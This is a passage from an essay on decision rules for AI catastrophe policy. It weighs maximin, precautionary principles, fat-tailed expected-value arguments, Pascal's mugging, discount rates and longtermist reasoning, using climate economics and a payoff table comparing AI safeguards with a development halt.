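The strictest of these is close to maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein argued that the rule would usually make people worse off but could be attractive when regulators can't assign probabilities or when extreme outcomes are unusually likely. In his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, he went further, arguing that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic. He still worried about applying it to technologies that might bring what he calls "miracles", enormous benefits of unknown probability. AI could be one of these technologies, and maximin would then ignore its potentially enormous benefits.

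Tokson applies maximin to AI, arguing that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can calculate, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case. He supported California's proposed SB 1047, which aimed to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. But maximin supports such a law only if the requirements would prevent the worst case. If only a halt would do that, the worst case is just as bad with the law as without it. Tokson calls the bill a small step in the right direction, and he accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers estimate that AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms. Both claims are sensible, but they rely on weighing costs against benefits, which maximin leaves out.

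### Does maximin require unlimited caution?

The economist Richard Musgrave objected to Rawls in 1974 that people would choose maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Anyone less cautious would accept a slightly worse minimum in return for a chance of much larger gains. Sunstein illustrates the objection with two options. The first almost certainly brings great wealth and welfare but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second.

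Sunstein replies that this is absurd only because the example states the probabilities. If they are unknown, nobody can accuse a person who follows maximin of giving up near-certain wealth to avoid a remote danger. But he accepts that the objection works when people know that the chance of disaster lies within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 percent. So a policymaker who is confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe is at most one in a thousand can't justify maximin by pleading ignorance. Someone who can't rule out a chance of 20 or 40 percent has a stronger case for maximin.

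Not knowing the probabilities isn't enough to justify maximin either, because the sizes of the outcomes matter. Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. A ban has the better worst case, but few people would ban a technology to avoid a loss that small. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much a society would give up by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities.

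In the payoff table, the payoff of a halt is 1,020 higher than that of safeguards if only a halt suffices, and 60 or 70 lower in the first two situations. These payoffs seem to favor a halt strongly, if the halt is itself safe. If AI without a catastrophe were worth about 2,000 instead of 100, a halt would lose nearly twice as much in either of the first two situations as it would gain if only a halt sufficed, but maximin would still recommend it.

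If people can eliminate the worst case by giving up almost nothing, they hardly need maximin to justify doing so. If they have to give up a lot, Gardiner's condition that they care little about the gains they give up no longer holds. A rule that covers the easy cases may still be useful, though, because governments have often got them wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where people used the lack of proof that it caused lung disease as a reason not to act until it was too late to prevent severe harm.

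People who have probabilities but want to be more cautious than expected value allows can take a middle position. The philosopher Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people can give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, while still giving better outcomes some weight. In one of her examples, a cautious person weights the better of two outcomes by the square of its probability. If that person applied this rule to the first two situations in the payoff table, she would adopt safeguards once the chance that they were necessary exceeded about 0.5 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for someone who maximised expected value.

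Buchak offers governments an ethical argument for caution. She thinks that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should presume they are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. This applies to future generations, who will live with decisions made now and can't tell us what gambles they would accept. Her argument justifies considerable, though not unlimited, caution. However, a government that rejects all the published probabilities can't use her method.

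### When every option is dangerous

Sunstein's best-known criticism is that a strong precautionary principle paralyses anyone who tries to follow it. If governments must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, they must also avoid regulations that create such risks, and almost every regulation does. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule that shows the problem. It rules out any option with some chance of a result below a fixed level. If a government applied this rule to the full payoff table and set the level anywhere above −1000, it would have no options left.

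Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. They point out that most versions require a threat of serious harm, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply is good in cases like asbestos, where regulating was far less dangerous than waiting. It is weaker for AI, because opponents of a long halt also warn of an irreversible catastrophe, such as a world authority that nobody could remove.

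According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel starts from the requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. A usable precautionary principle then has to specify the harm to avoid, how much evidence of a threat is enough, and the precaution to take. These three must be in proportion to one another, which Steel understands as two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the principle not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency requires the government to take the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

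Suppose officials want to avoid any result of −1000 and act on every danger that somebody can describe. They would have to impose a halt because AI might escape the safeguards, and avoid a halt because it might lead to permanent tyranny. This rule fails Steel's consistency test, so they need to require more evidence before acting on a danger. For instance, they could require that experiments or past events support each step on the way to the catastrophe. If the danger from AI met that standard and the danger from a halt didn't, they could consistently impose a halt. They would then have to check whether safeguards would also be enough, because if so, a halt would fail the efficiency test.

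Officials can't avoid the problem by demanding so much evidence that no danger qualifies, because Steel doesn't accept uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. He tells them to use the least demanding standard of evidence that doesn't lead to contradictory advice. His method therefore requires them to compare the evidence for the two dangers, but not to assign a probability to either. If the evidence is about equally strong for both, no standard will admit one danger and exclude the other, and a halt will fail the test however serious the danger from AI is.

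Steel also found in the historical record that governments had often responded too late to real threats, while most alleged cases of excessive precaution involved light, easily reversed measures or no regulation at all. One alleged case was a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This should give some reassurance to officials worried about excessive precaution, at least for modest AI rules. The record is little help in judging a long halt, which would be burdensome and expensive.

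Precaution can also conflict with other principles of good choice. Peterson considered a rule under which you reject whichever option is more likely to be fatal, and treat two options as equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose that two AI policies carry the same risk of extinction, but one is less likely to cause a recession. That policy is obviously better, but under the rule the two are equally good. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that such conflicts persist even when people can't compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes. Defenders of precaution had hoped to avoid the conflicts under those conditions.

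Defenders could drop the part of the rule about equally likely catastrophes and let other considerations break ties. Stewart acknowledges this possibility but proves that a version of the rule without that part runs into another conflict. His results are a serious problem for anyone who wants one precise rule that always puts avoiding catastrophe first. They matter less for Steel, who adjusts the principle to each case and doesn't give the worst outcome absolute priority.

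### Possible and plausible dangers

Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic seems to depend on probabilities. Sunstein notes that if officials can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, they must have some idea of how likely it is. The philosopher David Resnik tries to separate plausibility from probability by judging plausibility on scientific criteria, such as whether a threat fits with what we know and explains the evidence, and whether there are similar cases. By these criteria, a threat could be plausible even if we thought it almost impossible.

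Resnik's distinction makes sense, but it doesn't help maximin. If a plausible threat can be almost impossible, then under maximin an almost impossible threat can decide policy, which the plausibility requirement was supposed to prevent. The requirement therefore has to exclude very unlikely threats. Officials only need to judge whether a threat's probability is above some low level, which is much easier than estimating it exactly. For AI, even this judgment may be controversial, because the most sceptical forecasters give extinction a probability close to zero.

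Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, offers a way to examine arguments that start from the mere possibility of a disaster. The first step is to look for similar arguments that point in other directions. Somebody who argues for a halt because AI might escape control would have to consider what a halt might lead to, including the loss of AI's help against other dangers. Scientists then examine these possibilities and may refute some or make others more specific.

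The next step is to test for symmetry by checking whether an equally good argument of the same kind supports the opposite conclusion. If one does, the mere possibility of disaster gives no reason to prefer either option; otherwise, officials can say why the cases differ. Hansson treats a possibility as more serious if it involves something new, has effects with no limits in space or time, and interferes with complex systems. AI that surpasses people at everything would meet all three criteria. A permanent world government would also have effects without clear limits, but people know much more about oppressive governments than about machines more capable than themselves.

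On Hansson's criteria, the danger from AI probably deserves more concern than the danger from a halt, but the criteria don't show that the danger from AI is more likely. Novelty makes a danger harder to assess, and many new technologies that affected complex systems didn't cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks concern should depend on likelihood alone will want to know how frequently such technologies have turned out badly.

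In the last step, which Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, officials look for a decision they could defend afterwards however things turned out. A government that refused safeguards costing 10 would find that very hard to defend after a catastrophe they would have prevented, whereas it could easily defend the expense of safeguards it never needed. The hardest case is a government that relied on safeguards when only a halt would have worked. Its defence would depend on its evidence that the safeguards were good enough, and on how hard it had looked for evidence that they weren't.

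## Do extreme outcomes outweigh everything else?

Someone who thinks −1000 is too mild for a catastrophe could enter a much larger loss in the payoff table. If the loss were large enough, even a tiny chance of catastrophe would outweigh every other consideration. If this reasoning were sound, governments could justify great sacrifices for AI safety without settling the dispute over probabilities. Economists have examined this reasoning most closely in the context of climate change.

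### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) asked how much a society should give up now for people living about two centuries later. He measured those people's well-being by their consumption of goods and services, after subtracting the damage from climate change. His main result, which he called the "dismal theorem", depends on a forecast with a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes are probable enough to dominate averages.

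The fat tail comes from not knowing how widely outcomes could vary. Let *C* be future consumption, with today's level as 1, and suppose its logarithm follows a bell curve. Forecasters know the centre of the curve but have to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations, such as the findings of past studies. Because they can't rule out a large spread, they average the forecasts for all the spreads that remain possible. The averaged forecast looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but makes extreme outcomes much more likely. Far from the centre, its probabilities fall only as a power of the distance, while a bell curve's fall faster than exponentially. More observations raise the power, which thins the tail, but no finite number makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

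The next step uses marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption. In climate economists' usual formula, this value is 1/*C*^*η*, where *C* is consumption and *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99 percent of it. As consumption approaches zero, the value rises without limit.

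Weitzman then multiplied the value of an extra unit of future consumption by the probability. If the logarithm of consumption falls by *x*, the value grows as e^(*ηx*), while the probability shrinks only as a power of *x*. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product increases without limit as *x* grows. The expected value of an extra unit is therefore infinite, and if *η* is above 1, so is the expected loss. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer.

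The theorem assumes that people remain averse to risk however poor they become, so that marginal utility has no upper limit. It also assumes that forecasters start with no knowledge that would make very large spreads of outcomes exceptionally improbable or limit the damage.

Weitzman kept the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which society perishes. He derived this level from the rate, *λ*, at which people would trade consumption for a lower chance of perishing. If *λ* is 100, they would give up about 1 percent of their consumption to reduce that chance by 0.01 percentage points. With *η* at 2, the share of consumption they would give up to remove a probability *q* of perishing is *λq*/(1 + *λq*). For a probability of 0.5 percent, this is 33 percent of consumption if *λ* is 100, 83 percent if it is 1,000 and 98 percent if it is 10,000. Studies of what people pay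 for their own safety suggest a value of around 100 for a single life, but nobody knows the right value for a whole civilisation.

### Averages that depend on a cap

A simpler calculation shows why limiting the loss doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every loss is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds *x* is 1/*x*, so one loss in a thousand is greater than 1,000. The average loss is then infinite. Capping losses at *M* makes the average finite, but its value depends on *M* and on how fast the probability falls as *x* grows. The average is 1 + ln *M* if the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*, 2√*M* − 1 if it is 1/√*x*, and 2 − 1/*M* if it is 1/*x*².

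| Chance that a loss exceeds *x* | Average, capped at 1,000 | Capped at a million | Capped at a billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/*x*² | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/*x* | 7.9 | 14.8 | 21.7 |
| 1/√*x* | 62 | 2,000 | 63,000 |

With a tail of 1/*x*², an analyst can ignore losses above a thousand and hardly change the answer. With a tail of 1/*x*, each thousandfold increase in the cap adds 6.9 to the average, and with a tail of 1/√*x*, it multiplies the average by about 32. An analyst who doesn't know the tail's shape or the cap could defend any average from 2 to 63,000. Past losses, such as the death tolls of terrorist attacks, show the tail's shape only over the range they cover.

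*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) suggests a practical test for whether the rarest events are determining a policy. Planners who ignore earthquakes rarer than one in a hundred years might decide that nobody should build within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis, including rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the recommended distance barely changes, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the rarest earthquakes are determining the policy and the analysis never arrives at a best distance.

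### Replies to the theorem

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the distribution of outcomes may have a fat tail, but thinks it makes little sense to place infinite value on an extra unit of consumption. He thinks the value should become very large as people approach starvation, and then stop rising. He compares two forecasts of global warming that both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 20°C is 0.0045 percent in the thin-tailed forecast and 1.7 percent in the fat-tailed one. In his model, a rise of *T* degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + *T*).

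With *η* at 2, the expected value of an extra unit depends on where its value stops rising:

| Value stops rising at | Thin-tailed forecast | Fat-tailed forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the value stops rising at 6°C, the thin-tailed forecast gives the stronger reason to act, because it puts more probability on moderately severe warming. Pindyck is right that a fat tail doesn't always justify more caution. But the fat-tailed result more than doubles when the limit moves from 6 to 20°C, and nobody can observe where the limit should be. Weitzman expected this reply, and wrote that such limits replace infinity with a large number that depends on "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand".

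Nordhaus also rejects infinite values. He imagines a society that could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under the usual formula, it should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000, but no real society would do this.

He also shows that a tail can follow a power law, and so count as fat in the usual sense, without being fat enough to make the expected value infinite. If the probability of consumption level *C* shrinks in proportion to *C*^*k* near zero, the expected value of an extra unit is finite whenever *k* + 1 is greater than *η*. Using data on economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, Nordhaus estimated *k* at about 4.2 for all declines above a threshold and 2.4 for the very worst. At a *k* of 3, *η* would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, while Pindyck regards values of 2 or 3 as well within the consensus range.

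This evidence is reassuring about ordinary disasters, but a country in collapse can still trade with others and receive aid from them. A global catastrophe would leave nobody outside to help. The most extreme observations also come from a single country, Liberia.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for AI policy is that the theorem doesn't show which policy to adopt. The worst asteroid impacts might account for most of the expected loss, but if no available measure could prevent them, they would be irrelevant to the choice of measure. Similarly, structural arguments that AI is dangerous don't show which measures would reduce the danger.

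Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, include a protective policy in the analysis and find that society should spend only a finite amount on it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a catastrophe will reduce future consumption from 1 to zero, and people can put some of today's consumption into a reserve that is sure to survive. With *η* at 2 and no discounting, the first small amount saved has an infinite expected value. But once people have a reserve, adding to it is worth less, and the best amount to save is about 13 percent of today's consumption. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the best amount is about 0.6 percent.

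Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, objects to the assumption that a sacrifice today is certain to pay off in the future. A reserve, for example, is useless if nobody survives to consume it. Most AI safety measures are meant to lower the chance of catastrophe and can't guarantee anything to people living after one. Millner also points out that if *η*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption makes expected welfare minus infinity. Under this formula, a policy that cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 1 percent would have the same expected welfare as doing nothing. Putting an infinite value on the loss therefore makes it impossible to compare measures that reduce the risk without eliminating it.

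Millner also doubts that ignorance about the spread has to produce a fat tail. Weitzman's starting assumption is one accepted way of representing ignorance, but another, the principle of maximum entropy, leads to a thin tail. Millner thinks the theorem can still hold despite this objection, because people could reach zero consumption even if temperatures had an upper limit. He considers the objection to the utility function much stronger, because the usual formula was not designed for events that might end civilisation, and other formulas keep the expected loss finite.

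Replacing the formula raises the ethical question of how bad a society should consider its own destruction. Asking people may not settle it, since Millner shows that combining their preferences can produce an unlimited loss even if every individual puts a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be. This can happen because the few who are most averse to risk can dominate the total. He adds that the usual approach measures average welfare, so it handles catastrophes that change the population size badly.

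The critics nevertheless leave much of Weitzman's practical advice unchallenged. Nordhaus found no convincing evidence that climate change meets the theorem's conditions, but he still wants analysts to pay careful attention to extreme events. He mentions "robotic enslavement" as one such event. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

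Weitzman's list of possible nightmares included "runaway computer systems", although in 2009 he thought climate change was more worrying than the others. One of his reasons was that people know so little about how bad climate change could get, whereas astronomers have records of past asteroid collisions and can track orbits. By this standard, AI resembles climate change more than it resembles asteroids.

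But Weitzman admitted that he didn't know how much extra caution his theorem justifies, or how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power. A long halt to AI development presents the same difficulty, since the expected loss could be enormous with or without the halt. The theorem is a reason to study the worst outcomes instead of leaving them out of the analysis, but it provides no rule for how much to spend on preventing them.

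### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Expected value can lead to strange conclusions even when there are only two possible outcomes. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to reward you tomorrow. You are almost certain that he is lying, but he can always promise more. If there is no limit to how good a reward can be, a large enough promise will make handing over the wallet higher in expected value than keeping it.

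Phillips-Robins describes a similar argument, in which the mere suggestion that an activity could cause extinction would be enough to stop it. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a structure of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that figure, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be worth $600,000. If the estimated cost were high enough, governments should perhaps have banned accelerators altogether.

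Most people would reject that conclusion, but Phillips-Robins shows that it is hard to do so consistently. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives seems clearly better than certainty of saving one. Multiplying that chance by 0.99999 and raising the number of lives to the tenth power seems better still, since the chance hardly changes and the number of lives becomes vastly greater. If you keep accepting such trades, the chance of saving anyone drops to one half after about 70,000 of them, and to one in a million after about 1.4 million. By then you have given up the certainty of saving one life for a gamble that will almost certainly save no one.

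The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas turned this kind of sequence into a paradox. They argue that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- It recommends giving up any certain benefit for a tiny enough chance of something enormously better.
- At some point it allows people to turn down any increase in the prize, however great, to avoid a minute increase in risk.
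- It denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Another philosopher, Hayden Wilkinson, defends accepting the gambles because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues, for instance, that people who refuse them can end up with preferences that depend on remote events their choice doesn't affect. It would be odd if a government had to find out how much happiness there is in distant galaxies before it could choose a safety policy.

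Bradley Monton, also a philosopher, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. People who always maximise expected value could lose everything on gambles that almost never pay off. Many people behave as he proposes. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances.

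The difficulty with ignoring small risks is deciding what counts as one risk. Suppose a government ignores every risk below one in a million, and it faces a million independent hazards, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a disaster. It would ignore them all, although the chance of at least one disaster is about 39 percent. It could group the hazards, but the policy would then depend on how officials grouped them, much as maximin depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Phillips-Robins would tell agencies not to ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold.

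He prefers a Bayesian reply, which questions the probability rather than how people use it. Claims of enormous benefits or harms usually turn out to be wrong, so they deserve a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence for them. For example, suppose the benefits of most policies follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates that a new policy has a benefit of *x*, with a standard error of *x*. If the estimate's error also follows a bell curve, the best estimate after updating is *x*/(1 + *x*²). A claimed benefit of 1 then counts as 0.5, one of 10 as about 0.1, and one of 1,000 as about 0.001.

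In this example, bigger claims count for less because a bell curve gives vast benefits almost no probability. If the initial distribution had a fat tail, a vast claim could keep much more of its value. Weitzman argued that we can't learn from experience that the tail is thin, and concluded that the vaguer the probability of a disaster, the more seriously we should take it. Phillips-Robins concludes instead that the vaguer an estimate is, the more we should fall back on our prior beliefs. They disagree because they start with different assumptions about the tail, and we may never be able to settle by observation which is right.

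The Bayesian reply works best against someone like the mugger, who offers no evidence and can make his promise as large as he likes. It is weaker against a claim backed by a plausible mechanism and some observations. Structural arguments can show why a claim about a vast harm deserves more than the tiny probability a bare assertion would get, so they can matter even to people who rely on expected value.

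### Does the case for AI safety depend on tiny probabilities?

Many people who want governments to act on AI deny that the chance of catastrophe is tiny. Carlsmith puts it above 10 percent, and MIRI's leaders put it above 90 percent if governments don't intervene. Even the 3 percent that AI experts typically gave for extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament is far above the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. In the first two situations in the payoff table, any chance above about 0.9 percent favours safeguards, even though a catastrophe there is only ten times as bad as AI's full benefits are good. So someone who accepts a probability of a few percent can support safeguards without putting an astronomical value on human survival. A critic who calls this Pascal's mugging has to argue that the probability is much too high.

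The comparison is fairer when someone tells a sceptic that even a one-in-a-million chance is enough because extinction is so terrible. At that probability, a catastrophe would have to count as about −10 million to justify safeguards that count as −10. Someone who considers the loss of all future generations might find that figure reasonable. But the argument then depends almost entirely on the size of the loss, and an opponent could use the same figure to oppose safeguards that had a slightly greater chance of causing a catastrophe themselves.

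A measure can also be very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe that has a significant chance of happening. An official might think AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but that one research grant has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. If the official treated that chance as zero, every grant would look worthless, even if thousands of them together could substantially reduce the danger. It makes more sense to judge the research programme as a whole, but this supports funding the grants only if there is reason to think the programme would lower the risk.

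## How much does the case depend on the weight given to the future?

Safeguards against AI cost money now, while much of what they protect lies in the future. Even a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at a few percent has to decide how much weight to give a loss decades or centuries from now. Economists usually set that weight with a discount rate, and they have argued about the right rate most when studying climate change.

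### The Ramsey formula

Most of them start from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, the philosopher behind the Dutch book argument:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate on an extra unit of consumption. Part of it is pure time preference, *δ*, which gives people's well-being less weight merely because it comes later. The rest comes from growth. If consumption per person grows at rate *g*, future people will be richer, so an extra unit will do them less good. As in Weitzman's theorem, *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

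Growth is an empirical matter, though nobody can predict it well over centuries, while pure time preference is almost entirely an ethical one. Goulder and Williams (2012), in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation*, treat *η* as partly empirical and partly ethical, because researchers can study how much extra consumption improves people's lives, but not how much society should value the improvement. The philosopher Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, describes a thought experiment for finding your own *η*, in which money is taken from someone who has £50,000 and given to someone who has £20,000, but some is lost in the transfer. If you would approve as long as no more than 60 percent was lost, your *η* is 1. If you would accept a loss of up to 84 percent, it is 2.

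Under the formula, an extra unit of consumption can count for more in the future than it does today. This could happen if AI made people poorer, as in the worse version of gradual disempowerment, because *g* would be negative. With an *η* of 1 and almost no pure time preference, a fall in consumption of 2 percent a year would give a discount rate of about −2 percent.

### Stern and Nordhaus

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern recommended deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. He set *δ* at 0.1 percent, *η* at 1 and *g* at 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. His only reason for a *δ* above zero was the chance that something other than climate change would wipe out humanity. Nordhaus preferred a more gradual policy and a much higher rate, which Greaves puts at 5 percent and Goulder and Williams, using different inputs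 from his work, put at 4.3 percent. Many economists fall in between. According to Skeptical Science, a 2018 survey of more than 200 academics found surprisingly wide agreement on 2 percent.

| Weight of a harm that comes in | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At 1.4% (Stern) | 81% | 50% | 25% | 6.2% |
| At 2% | 74% | 37% | 14% | 1.9% |
| At 5% (Nordhaus) | 48% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.006% |

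Stern's rate gives a harm 15 years away less than twice the weight that Nordhaus's does, but it gives a harm 200 years away more than 1,000 times the weight. Whether the choice of rate matters therefore depends mostly on when people expect the harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the concerned experts expected AI to displace humans in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The choice of rate makes little difference to the case for acting now if the concerned experts' date is right, and an enormous difference if the sceptics' date is.

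The payoff table shows the same pattern. In its first two situations, safeguards are worth their cost if the chance that they are necessary is above about 0.9 percent. If the government pays that cost today and the catastrophe would come in 15 years, the chance has to be above 1.1 percent at Stern's rate and 1.9 percent at Nordhaus's. If the catastrophe would come in 200 years, the chance has to be above about 15 percent at Stern's rate, and at Nordhaus's rate even certainty wouldn't justify the cost.

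### Ethics or interest rates?

Stern argues for a very low *δ* on the grounds that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs, so curing a headache next century does as much good as curing one today. Greaves reports several replies, including that people may be entitled to favour their own generation, as they favour their own families, and that treating all generations equally may demand too much. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under some plausible assumptions, equal treatment would require people to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer anyway.

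In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) argues that the discount rate should match the returns people actually get on investments. In his own climate model, with his usual assumptions, including a *δ* of 3 percent and an *η* of 1, the best carbon tax for 2005 was about $17 a ton. Lowering *δ* to Stern's 0.1 percent raised the tax to $159. But when he also raised *η* to 2.25, so that the model again fitted observed returns and savings, the tax fell back to about $20. So people can give future generations nearly equal weight and still discount steeply, as long as they expect those generations to be much richer.

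Nordhaus also gives an example to show how strange the implications of low discount rates can be. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce the world's output by 0.01 percent from the year 2200 onwards. With Stern's assumptions, preventing this would be worth a one-time payment of about $7 trillion, or 15 percent of the world's consumption in 2006. If the wrinkle had only a 10 percent chance of occurring, preventing it would still be worth about $1 trillion. At conventional rates, preventing it would be worth very little, whatever its probability.

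Anyone who hopes that concern for the distant future can make up for missing probabilities faces a serious problem. The lower the discount rate, the more a decision depends on the probabilities of events centuries away, which are the hardest to estimate. A high rate removes this difficulty only by ignoring those events. Farber also notes that discounting assumes we can quantify future risks.

Goulder and Williams think much of the dispute comes from using one term for two discount rates. A government can use a rate based on ethical values to judge whether a policy would make society better off. It can use a rate based on returns to investment to judge whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off themselves. Both questions are reasonable when the harm is a loss of income, because a government can invest money now and pay future people for the damage. It can't do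 this for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the payment.

### Averaging over discount rates

In 1998 Weitzman proposed averaging the weights implied by the possible discount rates, rather than the rates themselves, when nobody knows which rate is right. Suppose 1 percent and 4 percent are equally likely to be right. A loss in 200 years has a weight of about 13.7 percent at the lower rate and 0.04 percent at the higher one, for an average of about 6.9 percent. A single rate of about 1.35 percent would give the same weight. For a loss in 15 years, the equivalent rate is 2.3 percent, close to the ordinary average of 2.5. The equivalent rate is lower for more distant losses because the higher rate reduces their weight to almost nothing, so the average depends almost entirely on the lower rate.

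The economist Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that a similar calculation leads to the opposite result. He asked what a unit invested today would be worth in the future, rather than what a future unit is worth today. After 200 years, it would be worth about 7 units at 1 percent and 2,551 at 4 percent. The average is 1,279, which corresponds to a rate of about 3.6 percent, and this rate rises over longer periods. Greaves reports broad agreement since then that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, though economists still disagree about why and under which conditions.

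Some governments already use discount rates that fall over time. British guidance from 2003 recommended rates that fall in steps from 3.5 percent to 1 percent for effects more than 300 years away, and a French report of 2005 recommended 2 percent for everything beyond 30 years. These rates make it harder to dismiss a danger merely because it is distant, but they hardly affect the case for preventing a catastrophe that might come within 15 years.

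### Why these rates fit extinction badly

The Ramsey formula gives the value of a small change in consumption for a given population. Greaves warns that it can't accurately compare two futures with very different levels of consumption, and that the standard framework leaves open how to compare populations of different sizes. Extinction would reduce both consumption and population to zero, so economists have to evaluate each possible future directly, which requires them to say how bad it is if people never come to exist.

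Growth also matters less in such a comparison. It is a reason to discount extra consumption, since richer people need it less, but not to value their lives less. The remaining reason to discount is pure time preference, on which Stern and Nordhaus differ widely.

Extinction 15 years from now would also remove every later year. Suppose each year of humanity's existence has the same value. If *δ* is 0.1 percent, Stern's rate, extinction in 15 years destroys as much value as about 990 present years. If *δ* stays at 3 percent, it destroys as much as about 22. (Nordhaus's model starts at 3 percent but slowly lowers the rate to about 1 percent over 300 years.) The results at these two constant rates therefore differ about 45-fold for extinction, compared with less than twofold for an ordinary harm at the same date. Most of this difference comes from people who are not yet born.

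### The argument from future generations

Some philosophers, including Greaves and William MacAskill, think the interests of future people should dominate the decision. They are longtermists, who start from the premise that people matter equally whenever they live. If humanity survives, far more people could live in the future than are alive today, so making survival even slightly more likely would do more good on average than almost anything else. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”* quotes an estimate of 10^52 future people. If that were right, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion would be worth 10^34 lives.

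The argument requires only some reduction in the probability of catastrophe, not agreement on what that probability is. But somebody must know that a measure lowers the risk over the long run. The argument also shares the weakness of other arguments from tiny probabilities of vast benefits, and it assumes that humanity would last long enough for all those people to be born.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) examines this last assumption with a simple model. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same extinction risk, *r* (here a risk, not a discount rate). The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and later risks stay the same, the expected value rises to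 *v*(1 − *r* + *fr*)/*r*. The gain is *fv*, which does not depend on *r*.

| Risk in every century | Expected future | After halving this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 49 centuries | 49.5 centuries | 0.5 centuries |
| 20% | 4 centuries | 4.5 centuries | 0.5 centuries |

Halving this century's risk is worth half the value of one century, however high the risk is. Where the risk is high, there is more to prevent now, but any survivors will probably die out soon afterwards. Lowering the risk by one percentage point gains a tenth as much when the risk is 20 percent per century as when it is 2 percent. Someone who thinks humanity faces great dangers in every century therefore has less reason to place an astronomical value on avoiding one of them.

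Safety still matters under Thorstad's result, because half a century of human life is worth a great deal, but a huge payoff depends on risk falling later, a possibility known as the "time of perils" hypothesis. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, halving this century's risk is worth 100 centuries instead of half of one. A long future requires very low risk. Even a risk of 0.001 percent per thousand years would leave humanity less than a 0.005 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

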